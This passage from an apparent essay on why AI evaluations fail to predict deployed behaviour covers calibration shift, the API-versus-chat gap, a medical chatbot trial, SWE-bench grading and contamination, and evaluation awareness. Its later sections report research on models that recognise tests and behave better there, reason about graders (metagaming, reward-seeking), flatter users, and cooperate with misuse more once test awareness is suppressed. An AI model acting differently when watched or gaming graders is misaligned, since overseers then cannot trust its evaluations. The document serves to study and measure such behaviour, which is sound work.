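In these cases, several things changed at once. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the weights and questions fixed and changed only how the model was run. It studied conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%.

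The version in their main experiments works as follows. The evaluator takes questions with known answers and records the probability that the model gives to each right answer. The evaluator then finds the cutoff c that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new question x, the method returns every answer y that reaches the same cutoff:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge c\,\}$$

The guarantee holds if the new probabilities come from the same process as the old ones, but developers often change that process. They may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), or change the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more extreme when it is low and more even when it is high.

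Suppose the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%, a cutoff chosen at temperature 1. On a question with two possible answers, the model gives the right one 20% and the wrong one 80%, so the set includes both. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16, because halving the temperature squares the odds. Its probability is now about 6%, so it drops out of the set. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, but the cutoff was chosen for a different temperature.

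Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on four benchmarks at 12 combinations of precision and temperature. In the table below, the deployed model always ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The cutoff came either from that configuration (matched) or from one of the other 11 (mismatched). The figures are averages over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Right answer in the set, matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
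|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On DBPedia-14, a mismatch affected some models far more than others. Coverage fell to 79.5% on average for Qwen2.5-3B but rose to 94.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator who worked out a correction on the smaller model and applied it to the larger one would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

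One remedy is to calibrate under every configuration and use the most lenient cutoff. This restored the 90% rate almost everywhere but made the lists of answers longer. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, the average list grew from 3.5 to 6 of the 14 categories. The remedy also protects only against configurations included in the calibration. The experiments used small models and questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory of which changes will do harm, so the figures shouldn't be read as estimates for a large chatbot.

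### Testing through the live product

The obvious check is to run the original evaluation through the product that users have. Suppose the retailer's engineers send their old test cases to the live assistant and use the old grader. If the assistant resolves about 40% of them instead of 90%, the live system differs from the tested one in a way that lowers its performance. If it still resolves 90%, the engineers should look at the requests or the grading instead. This is one of several tests for finding the source of a gap, and a company that owns the product can run it easily.

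Imitating the product is a poor substitute for testing it. OpenAI's worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 came mostly from a simulated environment that differed from the real one, and outsiders know much less about a product than its developer does. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems and to the closest matching models in the API. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Copying publicly circulated system prompts and varying the temperature and reasoning settings sometimes changed the results but didn't reliably close the gap. The matching is approximate because companies don't reveal exactly which model each chatbot uses.

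It is also unsafe to subtract 3.4 points from every API score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat product behaved worse. OpenAI offers these API models specifically so that developers can evaluate the chat versions.

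When the live product and the test setup give different scores, engineers can change one component at a time and repeat the evaluation. OpenAI did this after complaints about its coding agent (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). Its engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware, successive software versions and two months of prompt changes, and tested the effect of web search. They ruled out the prompt changes and web search as causes, and removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. They found several small problems, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions, but no single large one.

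Changing one component at a time can miss problems that involve several components. The brevity instruction in Claude Code hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. Adding it alone to an older prompt might have shown no effect, but removing it from the live prompt revealed the drop. Removal can also miss a problem when two faults each cause the same failure. If the retailer's assistant lacks permission to issue refunds and also can't reach the order database, fixing only one won't change the score. Testing every combination of six components, each in its old or new version, takes 64 runs. Adding each new component to the old system and removing each from the live one takes 14 runs, including one of each complete system, and catches most simple cases.

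Live products are also slow to test. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, the 28,659 questions in the six general benchmarks they started from would take 24 days to run once, so they used a reduced set of 858. Small changes also take time to detect. Marginlab, which runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code, can detect a change of about 13.8 percentage points from one day's results and 2.3 points from 1,400 tasks, or four weeks of results, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Four weeks of testing would therefore reveal a lasting drop of 3 points, but Anthropic withdrew the brevity instruction after four days. For the retailer, a test case that goes through the live product may also issue a real refund.

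A good result from testing the live product applies only to the conditions of the test. To make their comparison fair, Wang and colleagues opened a new chat for every question. They also switched off memory and, where they could, tools, though many real users have these features on. Results also go out of date. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

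Some faults depend on how a user's computer is set up. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault introduced in an October 1, 2025 release of OpenAI's coding agent. It appeared only in the public version and only with certain settings on the user's computer, where it silently changed how the agent ran other programs. By Fitch's account, the fault was still there when OpenAI published its investigation at the end of October, and it remained until he reported it in January 2026.

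## When tasks, users or grading differ from real use

Even when engineers evaluate the exact product that customers use, the results can be a poor forecast of how it behaves in deployment. The test cases may differ from what people send, or the grader may count something as a success that users wouldn't. There is a well-documented example of the first problem in medicine and of the second in software.

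### A trial of medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to act out medical scenarios, choose a course of action and name every condition they thought relevant. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles.) Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and a participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

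The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could each chat with one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now more than two years old.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who had no chatbot, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people with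 a chatbot named a relevant condition, about 47% of those without one did.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one at some point in a conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The test was also an unreliable way to rank the models. Llama 3 beat Command R+ by eight points when both worked alone, but in conversations Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so the new order may be due to chance, but Llama 3's lead had disappeared. People who used Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions of any group.

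Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues collected 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied far less than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

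The simulated scores also gave little basis for a correction. Across the ten scenarios, the slope relating simulated patients' success at naming conditions to real people's success was −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+. With slopes near zero, the best forecast of real people's success is almost the same for every scenario, whatever the simulated score. The margins on these slopes are wide (between 0.29 and 0.51 either way), so a moderate relationship may exist, but nobody could have relied on it to correct the scores.

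### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Of the 61 points lost between 95% and 34%, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* attributes 12 to patients' wording, 19 to back-and-forth conversation and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. It classes the first two causes as task assumptions. The two kinds differ in the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for instance who writes the question and how many turns follow. Let x be a prompt and y the model's response, and let P_B and P_D be their joint distributions in the benchmark and in deployment. Task assumptions are those that an evaluator can check by testing the hypothesis

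$$H_0: P_B(x, y) = P_D(x, y)$$

on a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards and what becomes of them, which no set of prompts and responses contains. The paper's other example is a trial in which health workers thought well of notes written with a model's help, though the model made them no better at deciding which patients needed tests. Anyone who had graded the model by the workers' opinion of the notes would have called it a success.

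The division matters because outcome assumptions take far more resources to test than task assumptions. A hospital can check task assumptions with recorded conversations, but it has to run an experiment with people to check an outcome assumption. By this accounting, better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. According to the paper, though, the division is really a spectrum, and some assumptions need both kinds of data.

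### What the last 30 points contain

The 12 and 19 points come from comparing measurements of the models' answers, while the 30 points that the paper attributes to outcome assumptions are the remainder. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same paper, attributes the 30 points more specifically to whether patients follow the model's advice, and gives the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis.

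The transcripts of the trial fit that account badly. Bean and colleagues found that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better at telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones than if they had picked at random.

A patient can't simply follow a model that suggests two or three conditions and is right about one, because the patient still has to decide whether to call an ambulance. The scoring didn't reflect this difficulty, since it gave credit for a single match and took nothing off for wrong answers. A participant who copied down every suggestion would have scored nearly 70%, so the idea that users failed to follow the models has some merit, but only under that scoring.

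*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) blames the models instead. On its reading of the same trial, they often brought up the correct condition but failed to ask for the missing detail or to make sure the final decision reflected that condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations in full and found failures by both users and models. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The model also gave opposite advice to two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

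Doctors don't rely on patients to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. An evaluator could tell from the conversation, without knowing what the patient did next, whether a model asked poor questions or failed to say which of three conditions was most likely.

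The size of the outcome share therefore depends on how the evaluator grades the conversation. If any mention of a relevant condition counts as a success, a model that lists the right answer among wrong ones passes, and the resulting loss is counted as the patient's mistake. If the grader looks only at the model's clearest final recommendation, some of those conversations fail, and part of the 30 points moves into the task share. How much would move is unknown, but an experiment could measure it by giving half of the participants the usual chatbot and the other half one that always ends with a single ranked recommendation.

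The remainder also includes effects of the trial's design. Participants earned £2.25 for acting out symptoms they didn't have, and a person in real pain may describe it better and pay more attention to the reply (or may panic). So 34% is not quite a deployment rate either. The 30 points are best understood as the part of the gap nobody has yet explained. The case for testing with real people still holds, since whether an explanation is clear can depend on who reads it.

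### Realistic wording can also raise a score

One comparison found that newer models did better when test questions were more like patients' own. As background, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In that study, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a trip to the emergency department, for more than half of the cases that doctors classed as emergencies.

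*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined whether the style of the test contributed to triage failures by giving five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched versions of the same cases. One version resembled an exam and constrained the answer, while the other was closer to how a patient would write. Accuracy was 63.6% on the exam version and 70.1% on the patient version.

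An evaluator who subtracted 12 points for patients' wording, based on the 2024 trial, would have moved this forecast in the wrong direction. The comparison used only 17 scenarios and tested models through an API because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region. It also involved no patients, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people struggle to use the models' answers.

Other details of the input also matter. In the ChatGPT Health study, the recommendation in borderline cases was far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when the text mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Real patients have family and friends who offer opinions, so a test that leaves these out will miss this effect.

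### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Grading can go wrong even when the inputs are real. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code as it was before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. In real use, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change.

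In March 2026, METR published a study that compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told where each one came from. The changes came from five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change and, if not, gave the main reason.

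Maintainers can also reject good work. To measure this, METR slipped in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by 0.68:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a grader with 68% sensitivity and 100% specificity. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change.

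The published averages imply that nearly 58% of the AI-written changes passed the automated tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about 33.5% after the adjustment. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The margins around METR's results leave out sampling error in the baseline, so the baseline is less certain than they suggest. The 68% baseline comes from 47 changes, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The gap would remain across that range, from about 15 points at the low end to about 29 at the high end.

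METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompting and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities (elicitation) would probably solve many of the code quality problems. The reviews weren't fully realistic. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI-written code.

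### A discount or a different target

Taking 24 points off the next SWE-bench score would be an unreliable forecast. The gap appeared in all three projects, which is some reason to expect it elsewhere, but its size varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Someone who had averaged the first two and applied the result to pytest would have been about 22 points too optimistic. With only one or two maintainers per project, it's also impossible to know whether pytest's code is harder for AI or its reviewer is stricter.

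The discount also varies between models. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

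The ratios in the last column range from 2 to 20, which gives no support to the idea that automated tests overstate every model's horizon by the same factor. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable, since most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar length of time, and rounding matters a lot when the horizon is two minutes. GPT-5 has the largest ratio, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

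It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, is relaxed about such gaps. He argues that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, progress soon makes up even a tenfold difference. The arithmetic is right, since a tenfold gain takes 10 to 20 months at that pace. But it shows only that models will soon reach today's automated figure when judged by the maintainers' standard. The automated figure will have risen too by then, so a forecaster will still need to know the ratio between them.

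The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes suggest that the gap combines two problems. Some changes passed the tests without fixing the bug, or broke other code. These are grading errors, because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model resolved the issue. Other changes worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The tests weren't designed to check for that, so the score doesn't measure whether a developer could merge the code. In the medical paper's terms, the assumption that a maintainer will accept working code is an outcome assumption.

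A fixed discount suits neither problem well, because better tests would reduce the first and the second may depend on something as small as whether the prompt tells the model to follow the project's style. The right discount also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. METR's 24-point gap compares AI-written changes with human-written ones, after adjusting for reviewers' strictness. The unadjusted gap of 35 points is better for predicting how many changes a maintainer will accept at first sight, because real maintainers are just as strict. METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. It adds that the gap perhaps makes the slowdown in its 2025 productivity trial slightly less surprising.

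### Tests that reject correct code

METR looked for bad changes that pass. A month earlier, OpenAI had published an audit that looked for good changes that fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

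The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details a correct solution doesn't need. For one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover features that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three issues, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

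The audited tasks were ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If no model could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement wasn't real.

In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. The faults include overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions, and tests that check too little and so pass unfinished work. The engineers found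 this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can explain at most 9.4 of those percentage points, so the model must also pass some tasks whose tests are too strict or whose descriptions are incomplete or misleading. It might guess well, imitate nearby code, or have seen the answer before.

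### Training on test items

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and many AI developers train on the code and release notes of those projects. This breaks the assumption that test inputs represent real use, because someone who reports a new bug is asking for a fix that doesn't yet exist.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

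OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short extract of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another task's description and fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

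These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of any score depends on memory, since a model may have memorized a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI does report evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, because training has exposed them to details that the tests require and the description omits. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much memory helped one model. A few of those successes may have been lucky guesses, though, and memory may also have helped on easier tasks.

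Overly strict tests make scores too low, while contamination makes them too high, and the two errors interact. Suppose a model can correctly fix 80% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and that the tests for 16.4% of the tasks reject every correct solution that lacks some unstated detail. Without any memory of the tasks, the model scores

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.164) \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose its successor is no better at programming but has learned the missing details for half of the faulty tasks. It scores

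$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.164 + 0.082) \approx 73\%$$

Contamination raises the score by more than six points, which happens to bring it closer to the true 80%. An evaluator who had learned to add 13 points to the first model's score would forecast 86% for the second. The amount of contamination can change with every new set of training data, so past errors are a poor guide to the next one.

### How many good changes the tests rejected

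The audit of SWE-bench Verified raises the question of whether METR overstated the gap. To save reviewing time, METR sent maintainers only the changes that had passed the tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected the rest. If the tests failed many good changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate would be higher than METR's figure.

| | Good change | Bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | Graded correctly | Score too high; METR looked here |
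| Fails the tests | Score too low; OpenAI looked here | Graded correctly |

METR had some evidence for its assumption. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change in only one task (3.7%). But METR didn't choose those changes at random, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI's 59.4%, which looks far worse, is the share of often-failed tasks whose tests or descriptions have serious faults. METR needed a different figure, the share of failed changes that a maintainer would have accepted. A maintainer might still reject a change that failed a faulty test, because the change may also be bad or, even if it works, have ugly code.

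METR's averages can be used to check how much this matters. About 42% of the AI-written changes failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of those, the adjusted gap falls from 24 points to about 22, and if they would have accepted 19%, it falls to about 12. The gap disappears only if they would have accepted about 39% of the changes that failed. They accepted the same share of the changes that passed, so this would mean that test results were unrelated to whether maintainers accept a change.

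The audit's numbers support a similar conclusion. If 16.4% of the tasks in METR's sample had faulty tests, every AI-written change for those tasks failed, and maintainers would have accepted 39% of those changes, the gap would be about 15 points. This calculation allows generously for the effect of faulty tests, because some models do pass such tasks. METR's assumption probably made the gap look larger than it is, but the audit's findings fall far short of explaining the whole gap.

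Contamination affects METR's comparison differently, because it can raise both the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate. A model that remembers the original fix will pass the tests and submit something close to a change the project has already accepted. For a bug reported after training ended, the model has no fix to remember, so both rates would probably be lower. It is unknown whether the gap between them would be wider or narrower, but maintainers could find out by reviewing AI-written fixes for such bugs.

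## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A test with realistic tasks and a fair grader can still mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this in emissions tests. A language model might learn to do it without anyone intending it, because a model that works out how a grader will score its output can earn more reward in training.

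Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025 for a model's recognition that it is being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Discussions of it often treat four different things as one. A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, say so, wonder what the test is assessing, or change its behaviour as a result. Only the change in behaviour makes the test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

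A model may be able to tell a test from real use, say without being asked that it is being tested, reason about how its output will be judged, or behave differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour contradicts the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. The other three are easier to measure, so most published figures are about them.

### Three measurements on GPT-5.2

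*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports all three for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's researchers collected transcripts of the model from real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and a range of traditional evaluations.

To measure the ability to recognise tests, researchers gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. To measure unprompted awareness, they also used GPT-5.2 as a monitor to search the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", OpenAI's word for reasoning about oversight or scoring that lies outside the task as described.

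| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Reasons about oversight or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
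| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look. The copy classifying the transcripts saw each one in full and was asked directly whether it was a test, whereas the model doing the task had no finished transcript, wasn't asked, and may never have considered the question. The clues were also crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. When the copy mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

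The 26.8% rate for scheming tests depends heavily on one of the 15 sets of tests it pools. That set, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplies more than half of the transcripts and has a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the other sets, the monitor found no unprompted mentions. If each set counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%.

The monitors also rated, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These averages include transcripts without any metagaming, so they partly reflect how often it occurs. They also depend on a monitor's reading of the model's reasoning, which can overstate the influence of metagaming. For example, a model might write that it had better be honest because someone may be checking, when it would have been honest anyway.

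### From recognition to an invalid result

The worry about evaluation awareness is an argument with several premises.

The model behaved well in the test.

1. (Recognition) During the test, the model took itself to be in a test.
2. (Contrast) In deployment, it seldom does.
3. (Dependence) The model behaves differently when it takes itself to be in a test.
4. (Relevance) The difference affects the behaviour that the test was meant to measure, and by enough to matter.

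Therefore the result is a poor forecast of how the model behaves in deployment.

The figures for GPT-5.2 support the second premise well and partly support the first. They are only weak evidence for the third and fourth, which need an experiment to test them.

Some algebra makes it clear what such an experiment has to measure. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes itself to be in a test, and b the same share in deployment. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and r₀ the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between test and use, the rates are

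$$\text{test} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0 \qquad \text{deployment} = b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_0$$

and subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{gap} = (a-b)(r_0 - r_1)$$

The gap disappears if either factor is zero. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless (r₀ = r₁) produces no gap. A model whose behaviour depends entirely on recognition also produces no gap if it suspects a test equally often in evaluation and deployment (a = b). Replaying real conversations is meant to reduce the first factor, the difference between a and b, and GPT-5.2's similar results for replayed and real conversations suggest that this difference is small when replays are used. To estimate the second factor, the difference between r₀ and r₁, researchers have to change what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same.

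### Telling a model, or steering it

The simplest way to change whether a model believes it is being tested is to tell it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model organism, a model deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study it. This one shows a marker behaviour when it believes it is being evaluated. Adding a line to its instructions saying that this was an evaluation made the marker more common, and a line saying that it wasn't brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too.

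The researchers built this dependence into the model, so the result can't show how common it is in ordinary ones. An ordinary model may also not believe what its instructions say about testing. Researchers therefore sometimes act on the model's internal state directly, with a technique called activation steering. They look for a direction v in the model's internal activity that separates tests from other situations, and add a multiple of it while the model works:

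$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the internal state at one layer of the model, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ suppresses whatever v represents.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested. According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this made the model mention tests less often and sometimes misbehave more.

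Anthropic compared several directions in Opus 4.6. Suppressing the one that separates tests from conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The other directions and random controls had much smaller effects. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Since Anthropic describes unsteered Opus 4.6 as about level with Opus 4.5, the effect of steering was larger than the difference between the two generations.

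The increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets up the system. Other evaluations changed little. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than its evaluations suggest. It also offers an innocent explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, the model would also wonder this about a request from a real criminal.

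For misuse, b should be the share of real misuse attempts in which the model suspects a test, which may be far higher than the share of ordinary conversations. If the model suspects a test as often in real attempts as in simulated ones, a and b are equal and the gap disappears. Thezvi remarks that this hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test. Anthropic could look for the same internal signal in real misuse attempts.

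A similar pattern appeared in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The summary also reports that the model was internally aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios, and suggests relying more on its behaviour in the other 71%. That is reasonable only if the two groups of scenarios are alike. If the model failed to recognise the milder scenarios as tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it would behave in the harsher ones.

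Steering experiments can underestimate or overestimate the effect of awareness. According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less but didn't always have much effect on awareness it didn't put into words. If so, the experiment compared a somewhat aware model with a slightly less aware one. The steered direction may also represent more than awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a small open model with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Suppressing a direction that mixes awareness with other traits could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

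### Changing what a model believes graders reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a related belief by further training. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers studied how far a model does what it believes its graders reward, even when users or developers want something else.

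The researchers wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, graders reward a feature f, such as a certain way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy's output had the feature:

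$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{graders want } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{graders want the opposite})$$

To take invented numbers, if the first copy used f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points. With only one copy, f might become more common just because the documents mentioned it, or because the model inferred that users want it too. Neither effect could easily produce a large gap between the two copies, since both read about both features and each has to choose between the grader's preference and someone else's.

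Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

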